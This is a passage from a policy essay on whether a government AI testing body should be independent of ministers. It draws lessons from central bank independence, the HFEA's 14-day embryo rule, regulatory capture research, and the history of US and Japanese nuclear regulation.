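| Finds 90% of dangers, minister blocks half the warnings | 90 | 110 | 12.1% |
| Finds 60% of dangers, free to warn | 120 | 80 | 9.1% |

When the muted monitor gives no warning, the chance of danger is five times as high as when the free monitor gives none, although their scientists are equally good. Better science would barely lower that risk. Even if the muted monitor found every danger, the risk when it gave no warning would still be 11.1%, which is higher than for a free monitor that missed four dangers in ten. So a government that argues for housing a monitor in a department to give it better access to secrets or models has to show that the gain in detection outweighs any loss of freedom to warn.

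The power to block warnings can also hurt an honest government. Suppose the minister never blocks anything, but a hospital believes that he blocks half the warnings. When the monitor issues no warning, the hospital will put the risk at 12.1%. If it accepts no more than 5%, it will refuse a model that it would have bought if a monitor he couldn't block had issued no warning. The government then loses some of the AI adoption it wanted, even though the monitor correctly judged the model safe. Ministers who want AI to spread might therefore choose to give up the power to block the monitor's warnings.

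But the argument depends on the public being suspicious. If the hospital wrongly trusts the minister, it treats a 12.1% risk as a 2.4% risk and buys the model. The government gets the adoption it wants, and patients bear the danger. Independence then benefits the public more, but the minister has less reason to want it and probably won't offer it. In the inflation model, people are never fooled for long because they see prices rise, but few people would ever learn that a minister had blocked a warning.

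Kydland and Prescott's preference for rules suggests a less drastic remedy than independence. The law could require the monitor to publish a result, good or bad, for every model it tests by a fixed date, so that a missing report would itself be a warning. This would work only if the minister could not cancel the test or order a false result. Like most simple rules, it would also need exceptions, in this case for findings that could help attackers. If the minister decided when those exceptions applied, he or she could still use them to withhold unwelcome results.

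### Has independence lowered inflation?

If the theory is right, countries that keep politicians away from monetary policy should have lower inflation and no worse unemployment. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen rich countries and found this pattern. Countries with politically controlled central banks tended to have high and variable inflation. There was little sign that political control affected the average level or variability of growth or unemployment. Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, a textbook chart of the inflation result, covers 1955 to 1988. The finding was more favorable to independence than Rogoff's theory, since he expected independence to make employment more variable.

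Sixteen countries is a small sample, and countries choose their own central banks. A country where people strongly dislike inflation might create an independent bank and also keep prices stable for other reasons. In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), Posen argued that the real cause of low inflation was the financial industry, which dislikes inflation and defends central banks that fight it. He scored seventeen rich countries from 1950 to 1989 on how united their financial firms were likely to be and how easily such a lobby could influence policy. A country one standard deviation higher on this score had annual inflation about 1.3 percentage points lower. Once he included the score, central bank independence had no significant effect. He also cited research which found that bringing inflation down raised unemployment more where central banks were more independent. The theory predicts the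 opposite, because a credible promise to keep inflation low should make it easier to reduce.

Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, compared 62 countries from 1973 to 1994. Among the eighteen richest, a simple comparison matched Alesina and Summers's finding, with inflation about 1.2 points lower where the central bank was one standard deviation more independent. The effect shrank by half and was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for past inflation, openness to trade, government debt and other differences. In the poorer countries, more independence went with higher inflation. These results weaken the early evidence, but a regression with eighteen countries and nine explanatory variables could easily miss a real effect. Campillo and Miron also found that the financial industry's opposition to inflation explained little, which weakens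 Posen's explanation as well.

The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* added that turning laws into numerical scores is questionable, and that some samples mixed periods of fixed and floating exchange rates, under which central banks behave very differently.

Recent researchers have much more data and can compare the same country before and after it changes its law. In *Long run inflation*, Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025) used a legal index of central bank independence covering 155 countries from 1972 to 2023, during which 348 reforms increased independence and 95 reduced it. They estimate that moving from the least independent quarter of the index to the most independent quarter lowers annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and 10.3 in developing ones, though the full effect takes years to appear.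 The estimate for developing economies deserves some caution because it is larger than their average inflation rate in the data, which was 9.3% on the paper's normalised measure.

In *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, Jung, Romelli and Farvaque used the independence of neighbouring countries' central banks to predict a country's reforms, in order to deal with the objection that countries choose their own laws. They measured how fast the money supply grew beyond the growth of the economy, and how close inflation came to its target. Reform improved both, with the full effect on money growth taking about ten years. Most of the benefit came from reforms before 2000, and the effect was not significant in autocracies. The method assumes that a neighbour's central bank law affects a country only by encouraging it to reform, which is doubtful for places like Europe, where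 neighbours were preparing for a common currency at the same time. The two papers share an author, a dataset and an index, so they are not separate confirmations.

Some newer work still finds no effect. Marginal Revolution's *What matters for central banks?* (2025), a blog post that reproduces a study's summary, covers 37 advanced economies during the calm decades before the pandemic. The general quality of a country's institutions was associated with good results, while central bank independence made no significant difference. This may differ from Jung and colleagues' finding because by then most rich countries had already made their central banks independent and inflation was low nearly everywhere. Jung and colleagues also discuss an earlier theory that reform does little where rulers can ignore the law or where other constraints already keep policy sound. If so, independence should matter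 most in the countries between those extremes.

Laws on central banks have continued to give them more independence. In announcing a survey of the subject, the Frankfurt research institute IMFS (2026) reported 35 increases and 7 decreases in legal independence after 2016. But governments have still exerted influence through appointments. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2024) studied governors' careers and press coverage of their appointments, and found that appointments became more political after reforms meant to keep politics out. SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline* cites a study of 118 central banks in which about a tenth faced political pressure in an average year of the 2010s, including some with strong legal protection.

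*The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026), an International Monetary Fund paper, examined 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies since 2000. Inflation and people's expectations of it were both higher and more volatile under governors appointed for political reasons. A government that picks a loyal governor may also be overspending, so the appointment may not be the whole cause. Still, this is closer to a test of actual independence than any score based on statutes.

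Central bank independence probably reduced inflation in many countries where inflation had been a serious problem. The evidence also suggests that a new law making an AI monitor independent might achieve little for several years, and that a government could undo much of the law's effect by appointing a sympathetic director.

### How far AI risk resembles inflation

Statisticians publish an inflation figure every month, and most people accept it. Many central banks have a numerical target, such as 2%, so a legislature can see within a year or two whether the bank is missing it, even if deciding whose fault that is takes longer. Jung and colleagues could score a central bank's credibility by subtracting one number from another.

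An AI monitor's performance is hard to score because there is no agreed unit of danger, and no legislature has said how much danger it will tolerate. If the monitor warns about a model, the developer fixes it, and no harm follows, the warning may have prevented a disaster or may have been wrong. Ten years without a disaster could mean that the monitor did its job, or that disasters are rare and one had not happened yet.

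Reputation restrains a government only if people can catch it breaking its promises, and hidden warnings about AI are much harder to notice than rising prices. A formal guarantee of independence is therefore more valuable for AI monitoring than for monetary policy. But the public would have just as much trouble catching an independent monitor that was lazy, alarmist or captured by the industry. Central bankers have a lot of freedom partly because others can check their results. The case for giving an AI monitor similar freedom is weaker because there is no similar check on its work.

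Rogoff's advice about choosing a delegate is also harder to follow. The equivalent of his inflation-hating banker is a director who fears missing a danger more than raising a false alarm. Suppose such a director increases detection in the invented example from 90% to 95%, but only by also warning about a fifth of the safe models. A model that gets no warning now has a 1.5% chance of being dangerous, instead of 2.4%. But the monitor wrongly warns about 160 of every thousand models, and only 54% of its warnings are right. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad the missed dangers are. Experts disagree enormously about that, so a government could appoint a cautious director without anybody knowing whether the director was far too cautious or not cautious enough.

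Posen's objection also has some force here. He thought central bank independence survived where a powerful group was ready to defend it even when its effects were painful. Commercial banks could play that role because they want stable prices and have good access to ministers. The best-organised group with an interest in AI monitoring is the AI industry, which will sometimes want a warning softened. Hospitals, insurers and banks that fear cyberattacks could form a rival lobby, but they also want to use the technology. A monitor with strong legal protection but few powerful supporters might lose that protection after its first warning that costs companies money.

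Finally, a central bank can act by itself. When a legislature gives control of interest rates to a body like the Federal Reserve, whose governors have some legal protection from dismissal, it takes a tempting decision away from politicians. A monitor without regulatory powers can only inform people. Ministers keep the power to decide, which makes the monitor's independence easier to grant but also leaves them with much of the temptation. They can still allow a model to be launched after the monitor has told the public that it is dangerous.

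## The democratic case for keeping the monitor in government

Some people think ministers should keep the power to hold back AI models. Suppose a new model helps chemists find drugs but also helps criminals break into hospital computers. Some patients might die if its release is delayed by six months, and others might die if it isn't. Testers can roughly estimate both numbers, but testing can't settle how a country should weigh one group of patients against the other, or how much a small chance of catastrophe should count against nearly certain benefits. Somebody has to make that choice, and in a democracy voters expect to be able to remove whoever makes it badly.

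### How much risk to accept

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former central banker, argues that democratic control matters even when the experts are good. Voters who are furious with a government can still support the system of government, because they can replace the people in charge at the next election. They cannot vote out an independent agency, so if it fails badly, they may slowly lose trust in the system itself. On AI, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also leaves decisions about acceptable risk to a government answerable to Parliament.

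In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker argued that an agency should not be independent just because its staff know more than ministers do, which is the usual reason given. Those experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. He would protect an agency from day-to-day politics only if it passed seven tests, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints from his book. He wrote the tests with central banks and regulators in mind, so the verdicts on AI in this table are not his.

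| Tucker's test | Testing models and publishing results | Stopping a release |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature can specify the goal | Passes. A law could require accurate reports on what each model can do | Fails for now. No legislature has said how much danger is too much |
| Society's preferences are fairly stable and concern a major social cost | Probably passes. Few people want to know less about dangerous models | Fails. People disagree about how to trade safety against growth |
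| The government has trouble keeping its promises | Passes. Governments have reasons to hide bad news | Passes. A government may want a popular launch to go ahead |
| The agency's tools work, and outside experts can judge them | Doubtful. The tests are immature, though outside experts exist | Doubtful. An order can hold back an unreleased model but cannot recall one that people have downloaded |
| The agency makes no big choices about values, about who gains and loses, or about political power | Mostly passes, though testing methods involve some value choices | Fails. Each order would help some companies and patients and hurt others |
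| The legislature can oversee the agency | Passes only if legislators can see the results | Doubtful. Much of the evidence would be secret |
| Public esteem can keep officials to their task | Passes. Scientists care about a reputation for accuracy | Doubtful. Nobody can prove that a model the agency stopped would have done harm |

Even specialists disagree about what AI regulation is for. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* and asked which goals would serve the public interest. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but the experts named 14 goals in all, including innovation, competitiveness and community empowerment. An agency that could stop releases would have to rank these goals, and Tucker wants elected politicians to make that kind of choice.

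Failing a test does not always rule out independence. Money and Banking, a blog on financial policy, applied the tests to the US Federal Reserve and found that its work on keeping the financial system resilient met them less well than its work on inflation. The law does not set a tolerable frequency for financial crises, and much of the information about banks is confidential. The blog still favoured independence for this work because politicians are tempted to let a boom continue. Tucker was harsher about bank supervisors who say they cannot publish a bank's condition. Legislators cannot judge these supervisors until a bank fails, which he called a "trust us" regime. An AI tester that kept its results secret would have the same problem, whether or not it was independent.

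An independent monitor fares much better under Tucker's tests than an independent regulator does. A monitor that only publishes findings is close to the expert adviser he suggested as an alternative to delegating power. Britain already has a small body like this, the National Data Guardian, which issues guidance on health data but has no regulatory powers. The Tony Blair Institute suggested the Guardian as a model for AISI because it has statutory independence from the health department.

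Publishing is also a form of power, because a sufficiently alarming report could make a launch politically impossible even if the minister thought the benefits were worth the risk. Tucker acknowledged a similar problem when he said that a central bank giving public advice on matters outside its powers would need a carefully designed law. But voters cannot hold a minister responsible for ignoring a warning they never heard about. So although the value argument is a good reason to leave the decision with ministers, it is a poor reason to let them control what voters know about it.

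### Assessing risk and deciding what to do about it

This reply works only if testers can report a danger without also deciding what to do about it. The classic attempt to separate the two is the US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which Congress requested after bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. The report defines risk assessment as the use of facts to describe how a hazard affects people's health, and risk management as the choice of what to do, based on that assessment and on engineering, economic, social and political concerns.

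A chemical risk assessment has up to four steps. Scientists find out whether the chemical causes harm, how the harm depends on the dose, and how much of the chemical people are exposed to. They then describe the overall risk and how uncertain it is. AISI's cyber tests mostly belong to the first step. They show that a model can break into a simulated network, but not how many criminals would use the model or how many real networks they would break into. A minister deciding whether to allow a model's release would also want to know those things.

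But assessment also involves value choices, as the council's committee agreed. When data are missing, scientists have to make assumptions. For example, if they know what a high dose does, they need a mathematical model to estimate the effect of a low one, and the evidence may not be enough to determine which model is right. The committee called these choices "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from the larger choices about what to do.

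AI testers face similar choices. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 2 attempts out of 100. The testers could accurately report that it fails 98% of the time, or that an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Which figure they put first depends on how persistent they expect attackers to be and whether they would rather risk needless alarm or false reassurance.

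The committee proposed making such choices visible. Agencies would agree on guidelines in advance and publish a written assessment, including its assumptions, before making any important decision. Independent scientists would review the assessment. Their criticisms would not bind the agency, but it would have to discuss the important ones publicly. An AI monitor could work the same way, with the legislature approving its guidelines. Elected politicians would then have a say in the value choices without being able to change the result for a particular model. The guidelines would need frequent revision, though, because a test that is hard for this year's models may be easy for next year's.

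The same committee advised against moving risk assessment into a separate organisation. It looked at four American agencies and found no clear evidence that keeping scientists further from policymakers made their work less political. Supporters of government-housed AI monitors can fairly cite this, but the committee was asking whether scientists should work apart from regulators, not whether a minister should be able to block their report. North (1993), a former committee member, wrote in *Issues in Risk Assessment* that most of the recommendations were about summarising science for decision-makers, and that they included making assessments public before a decision. Neither AISI nor CAISSI has a duty to do that.

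### Secrets, speed and the minister's attention

A tester close to ministers may also know more about threats. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has said that rogue actors are interested in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. If testers know which step in building a weapon a group is stuck on, they can check whether a new model would help with it. Intelligence officers may share such details more readily with a colleague in government than with a public body whose board members they have never met.

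Being close to decision-makers can also save time, which is part of the White House's coordination argument for moving CAISSI's leaders. The National Research Council's committee expected separate assessors to be worse at producing timely reports on what decision-makers needed to know. It also thought decision-makers should talk to the scientists directly to understand how good the evidence was and how much the result depended on assumptions.

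Finally, ministers may listen to people they see every day. Tucker's slides quote Field Marshal Alan Brooke, the head of the British army, after a row with Winston Churchill in 1944. Brooke said that if he ever pretended to agree with Churchill, Churchill should get rid of him, because he would be no more use. A tester like Brooke might prevent more harm in one private meeting than a public body could with a year of reports. But this requires both a blunt adviser and a leader who will put up with one.

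The law can provide much of the secrecy and speed without putting the monitor under a minister. An independent AI monitor could handle classified material, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. A statute could require the monitor to tell ministers about a serious finding within hours and let it publish a version that is safe to release later. The National Research Council's committee made a similar exception for emergencies, in which an agency would act at once and have its assessment reviewed promptly afterwards.

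It is harder to guarantee that ministers will listen to the monitor. Tucker thinks independent central bankers should advise ministers privately on matters that affect the bankers' work, and may repeat that advice in public if it is closely tied to their legal mandate. An AI monitor with the same right to speak publicly would be harder to ignore than an adviser who could only resign. But ministers would probably say less in front of someone who might contradict them in public, so the monitor would still lose some early influence.

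### Weakness and capture

Ministers may not defend a monitor they cannot direct. Supporters of government-housed bodies worry that, without that support, a monitor would give in to the companies it tests, which have far more money and know far more about their own models.

The economist George Stigler made this worry famous in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes his claim that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. In the classic version of the theory, established firms want strict rules because these keep out competitors. Each firm has a lot to gain and lobbies hard, while each customer loses only a little and may not notice. A leading AI company, for example, might support an expensive licence that it could easily afford but a small rival could not.

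Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), wanted stricter standards for calling something capture. Under their definition, regulation must repeatedly move away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry must have intended this and worked for it, so a rule doesn't count as capture just because companies like it. Carpenter also described a kind of capture in which industry weakens regulation instead of using it to keep out rivals. This kind is the more likely danger for an AI monitor, which might delay a report, leave out a failed test, or let the company choose the questions.

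Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules more than strict ones. The form of industry influence they mentioned most often was agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers think about, followed by advocacy and the funding or shaping of academic research. But most did not think the industry had captured American AI policy at the time of the interviews, which took place before the Trump administration took office. The researchers did not contact anyone at companies that develop AI models.

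One theory of capture is that companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this with 2,664 comments that people and organisations sent to American federal agencies about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the theory, but companies can also influence officials in private meetings, which leave no public comments to study.

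In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues catalogued 27 ways companies can influence AI regulation and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Companies' efforts to shape how people talk about AI were among the most common. The researchers argue that governments often take part, citing the delay of Britain's AI bill and the European Commission's willingness to "simplify" the AI Act. They acknowledge that their count doesn't show how common capture is, because they chose articles likely to be about it. Some of their examples would also need more proof to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, since a government can delay a bill for its own reasons.

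Still, these examples weaken the claim that closeness to ministers protects a monitor, because a company can try to influence the minister instead of the testers. Being part of a government has not given AISI power over companies either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls AISI's reliance on companies' voluntary cooperation its clearest failure.

Private evaluators have neither a minister nor a legal right of access, which can weaken their independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that assessors who hope to see a company's next model may soften their criticism of the current one. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with privileges similar to employees'. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), tensions over what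 the evaluators may publish already threaten their independence.

Distance from ministers could make capture worse if it left a monitor dependent on companies' goodwill. A legal right to obtain models would reduce that dependence whether the monitor was inside or outside government, but it would not deal with every kind of pressure. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would attract many interest groups besides the technology industry. For instance, workers who feared for their jobs might press a monitor to exaggerate the danger, and a minister who needed their votes might agree with them.

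### Somebody else to blame

Ministers may also support an independent body for the wrong reasons, such as avoiding blame. Tucker complains that American legislators find it too easy to hand power to agencies without giving them clear goals, and his *How the European Central Bank and Other Independent Agencies Reveal a Gap* describes elected governments as tempted to "pass the buck" to central banks. A legislature could do the same with AI by telling a new agency to keep it "safe" and leaving the agency to work out what that means. Ministers could then join in the complaints if the agency stopped a popular model, and truthfully say they hadn't made the decision if it allowed a model that caused a disaster.

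This objection is strong against a regulator with a vague task but weaker against a monitor that cannot stop a release, because ministers or companies would still decide. A dated public warning would also make it hard for a minister to claim ignorance. A government-housed monitor can provide a better excuse, since a minister can say that the government's own experts tested the model and then refuse to publish the results.

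However, a minister who fears blame might follow every public warning automatically. The monitor would then be deciding how much risk to accept, without the legal power to do so. For agencies that do have power, Tucker proposes that the law should spell out any right ministers have to overrule them, and that ministers should have to use it openly. A similar rule for a monitor could state that ministers are expected to disagree with some warnings and to explain why publicly. Disagreeing would then look less like negligence. But a minister would still need some courage to disagree, because the published explanation would be very embarrassing if the model later killed people.

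### Fourteen days: the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority

Britain has tried a middle course on another subject where science and morality are hard to separate. In 1982 the government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in response to advances in IVF, as Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* recounts. The committee reported in 1984, and Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990. The act created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses and inspects fertility clinics and embryo research.

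Parliament made the central moral choice itself. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), nobody may grow a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days, or after the primitive streak appears. The streak is an early line of cells that marks where the body will form. Warnock wanted a limit that was easy to enforce, and BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her explanation that "everyone can count up to 14".

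This largely answers the argument about values. Elected politicians decide how much protection an embryo deserves, and the HFEA decides whether a laboratory may do a particular experiment within that limit. The HFEA can refuse a licence, a kind of power that does badly on Tucker's tests when the agency must also choose the goal. Here Parliament has already chosen the goal, and anybody can check whether a laboratory has exceeded the limit.

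A legislature could try something similar with AI. It might ban the release of any model that gives an untrained person working instructions for any weapon on a set list, and let an independent body judge whether a model does so. The body would still have to decide how hard to try to extract the instructions, and how reliable the instructions had to be. These choices are smaller than deciding how much danger society should accept, but they are harder than applying a fixed limit of 14.

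#### When the science overtakes the law

For many years the 14-day limit barely restricted scientists, because they could not keep embryos alive that long. The HFEA says this is now increasingly possible and wants Parliament to extend the limit, which the authority cannot do itself. Under its proposal, researchers could apply, case by case, to grow embryos for up to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

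The HFEA first called publicly for concrete reforms in 2020, according to its *Modernising fertility law*, and it published detailed proposals in November 2023. The government had still not formally responded by about the middle of 2026, according to PoliticsHome. In a House of Lords debate that June, Baroness Deech, a former chair of the authority, pointed out that Parliament had updated the 1990 act by statute only once, in 2008. The debate, recorded in Hansard (2026), also covered developments that Parliament had not foreseen when it passed the act. Scientists can now build models of embryos from stem cells, for which they have a voluntary code. Online fertility companies can arrange a patient's treatment without coming under the HFEA. The authority also cannot fine a clinic, so its main penalties are to suspend or remove the licence, which may harm patients in the middle of treatment.

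Some of this delay comes with letting Parliament decide. The HFEA thought there was public support for a longer limit if regulation was strict. Right To Life UK, which campaigns against embryo research, complained that the HFEA had ignored overwhelming opposition in its own consultation. Both could be right, because people with strong views are more likely to answer a consultation. Thompson, writing as the HFEA's chief executive in *The special status of the embryo 40 years after the Warnock report*, argued that the law should not change just because scientists can do something.

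A clear limit also doesn't ensure that the body enforcing it does so well. Lord Winston, a fertility specialist, told the House of Lords that HFEA inspectors had praised his laboratory one year and condemned it the next, although nothing they had praised had changed. His account concerns only one laboratory, and he was himself subject to the authority's decisions. But a scientist in his position cannot easily get voters to remove the inspectors.

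AI would put much more strain on this arrangement. If Parliament had defined a dangerous model as one that could break through AISI's hardest simulated network, the definition would have gone from covering none of OpenAI's models to covering its best ones within a few months. Most bills take longer than that to become law. For this reason, the Tony Blair Institute's paper recommended leaving technical thresholds to expert bodies instead of writing them into acts of Parliament. But whoever sets the threshold makes much of the value choice, so this would give unelected officials a lot of the power that the 14-day rule keeps from them.

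As a compromise, Deech suggested letting a statutory instrument extend the 14-day limit for embryos. A statutory instrument is a short piece of law that a minister makes under an existing act, often with a vote in Parliament. For AI, the monitor could publicly recommend a new threshold, and the minister could have a month to put it to a vote or explain why not. That would be much faster than passing a new act, but it would leave legislators little time to understand what they were voting on.

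Parliamentary delay also affects embryo research and AI differently. Embryo researchers have to stop at 14 days unless Parliament changes the law, so delay mainly holds back knowledge and possible treatments. AI companies can generally go on releasing more powerful models while Parliament does nothing, so delay mainly reduces safety. To get the protection that the HFEA provides, a legislature would first have to ban certain models unless they had a licence. Companies and their customers would then lose out whenever Parliament was slow to update the limit, and they would have good reason to press for a looser one.

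## Separating safety from promotion in nuclear power and food

Parliament never asked the HFEA to make the fertility industry grow. Other safety bodies have had to promote the industry they regulate, so delaying a licence for safety reasons also counts against them as lost growth. This can affect even honest officials' decisions, because a delay angers the applicant straight away, while the accident it might prevent will probably never happen, or will happen after the official has changed jobs.

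The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty in force since 1996, requires each member country to ensure "an effective separation" between its nuclear regulator and any organisation concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy. The treaty has no penalties. Governments report on their own compliance and question each other about it at regular meetings.

### The reactor near Detroit

In 1954, the US Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage a commercial nuclear industry and protect the public from it, while continuing to make nuclear weapons. Walker and Wellock (2010), both historians at the agency that later took over the AEC's safety work, found in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that the AEC took safety seriously but treated growth as more urgent. They also found that its officials more readily assumed that somebody would solve a safety problem than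 that companies would build reactors.

A clear example is from 1956, when a group of power companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, designed to produce more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the commission was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony.

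The AEC refused to give the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to its congressional oversight committee only if the committee kept it confidential. It then approved construction by three votes to one. One of the three, Harold Vance, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said waiting might delay "a very important program".

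In the AEC's defence, the permit was conditional, and the companies still had to answer the safety questions before they could run the reactor. But refusing an operating licence is much harder once a company has spent millions on a building. In 1966, after the reactor had opened, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

Congressional staff considered splitting the AEC after the 1956 dispute but advised against it, mainly because they thought it would be hard to recruit good people for purely regulatory work. Congress instead made the ACRS a statutory committee in 1957, and required the AEC to publish the committee's reports on licensing cases and hold public hearings on every reactor. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because they were attached to an insurance bill it badly wanted. The committee still had no power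 to stop a reactor, but the AEC could no longer keep the committee's advice on licences secret.

### What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gained and lacked

By the early 1970s, many people no longer believed the AEC. Walker and Wellock quote a student who heard a government radiation expert debate a critic and thought the expert sounded good, but "we can't believe him". Some of this distrust was unfair. In 1971 the AEC proposed cutting the permitted radioactive releases from power plants by a factor of about 100, over the industry's protests, but many critics doubted that it would enforce the new limits.

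In 1974 Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate promotion from regulation. Their reasons differed, and President Nixon hoped that a new agency would license plants faster. The safety half of the AEC became the NRC, an independent commission with five members. The other half became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Both agencies survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

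The split's main benefit was to give the NRC final authority over safety. Under the AEC, commissioners who wanted more reactors could overrule the safety staff. The NRC (2014) credited the split with making oversight of the industry credible. But the NRC inherited rules and assumptions from the AEC, including the belief that a large broken pipe was the most likely cause of a serious loss of coolant.

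The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had no duty to promote nuclear power, but this separation was not enough to make it a good monitor. In March 1979, four years after the separation, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and warned the operators. After the accident, the NRC set up an office to study such reports and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant.

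In *TMI Lessons*, Devanney quotes a presidential inquiry's conclusion that the NRC, with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety, but doubts that reorganisation helps, because it gives officials no reason to care whether electricity is cheap. Twenty years after the Three Mile Island accident, the watchdog group POGO made the opposite complaint in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), accusing the NRC of letting the industry leave serious safety problems unfixed for years. Both complaints could be right, since a regulator may be slow to license new plants and also reluctant to close old ones.

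### The White House and the commission since 2025

President Trump took up the first complaint in a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). He said that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. He blamed this on the agency's attempts to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without considering the drawbacks.

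The figure is a poor measure of the NRC's strictness, because American power companies stopped ordering reactors after 1978 and the agency could not approve plants that no one had applied to build. Still, slow licensing was one reason companies lost interest. Walker and Wellock compare Yankee Rowe, a small plant whose owners applied for a permit in 1956 and could run it in 1960, with Seabrook, whose owners applied in 1973 and waited until 1990. A body responsible only for safety gets no credit for the electricity a new reactor would produce or the coal it would replace.

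Trump told the NRC to make "facilitating nuclear power" part of its mission and to weigh the economic and national security benefits of reactors alongside safety. He ordered it to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, cut staff, rewrite its rules with the help of the White House budget office, and reduce the ACRS to the minimum the law allowed. He could cite a 2024 act in which Congress told the NRC not to limit the use of nuclear energy unnecessarily. But the new mission brought back part of the conflict between promotion and safety that Congress had tried to end in 1974.

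In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029, according to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Blasts Trump for Illegally Firing NRC Commissioner* (2025). Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* noted that no president had fired an NRC commissioner before. The email to Hanson gave no reason, but a White House spokeswoman told NPR that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction" (*President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). Whether the dismissal was lawful depends on the president's wider power over independent agencies. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that supports nuclear power, warned that arbitrary removals created uncertainty that could delay new reactors.

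By September 2026, the NRC was revising 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked what would make the NRC restore a rule it had removed, and requested any written dissents from its staff. They were especially worried about a proposal to use fixed thresholds instead of requiring companies to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. Acharya (2026) reported in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, had defended the agency's autonomy in June while arguing that rising demand for electricity required faster licensing.

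The first major change to reactor rules under Trump's order came in October. It lets companies support an application with safety work that the Department of Energy or the Department of War did on a demonstration reactor. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC says it will still evaluate commercial projects independently. Using existing test results is sensible, but the Department of Energy inherited the AEC's role of promoting nuclear power. The order had gone further than the rule by telling the NRC not to revisit risks that those departments had already addressed.

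In November the NRC narrowed the work of the ACRS, the committee whose advice the AEC had withheld in 1956. Under the rule, the committee will concentrate on important safety issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change, which could let experts spend less time on familiar designs and more on new ones. But an official who wanted to avoid an awkward review could now argue that a design was not novel enough to need one.

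These changes show that a president can push an independent safety agency towards promotion without a new law, at least when Congress has recently asked for something similar. They don't show that American reactors have become less safe. Many of the changes are only weeks old or still proposals, and serious accidents are too rare to reveal their effects quickly.

### Japan: a safety agency inside the energy ministry

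In 2001, after joining the Convention on Nuclear Safety, Japan put its new Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. International reviewers visited in 2007 and judged the agency effectively independent, but suggested making this clearer in law.

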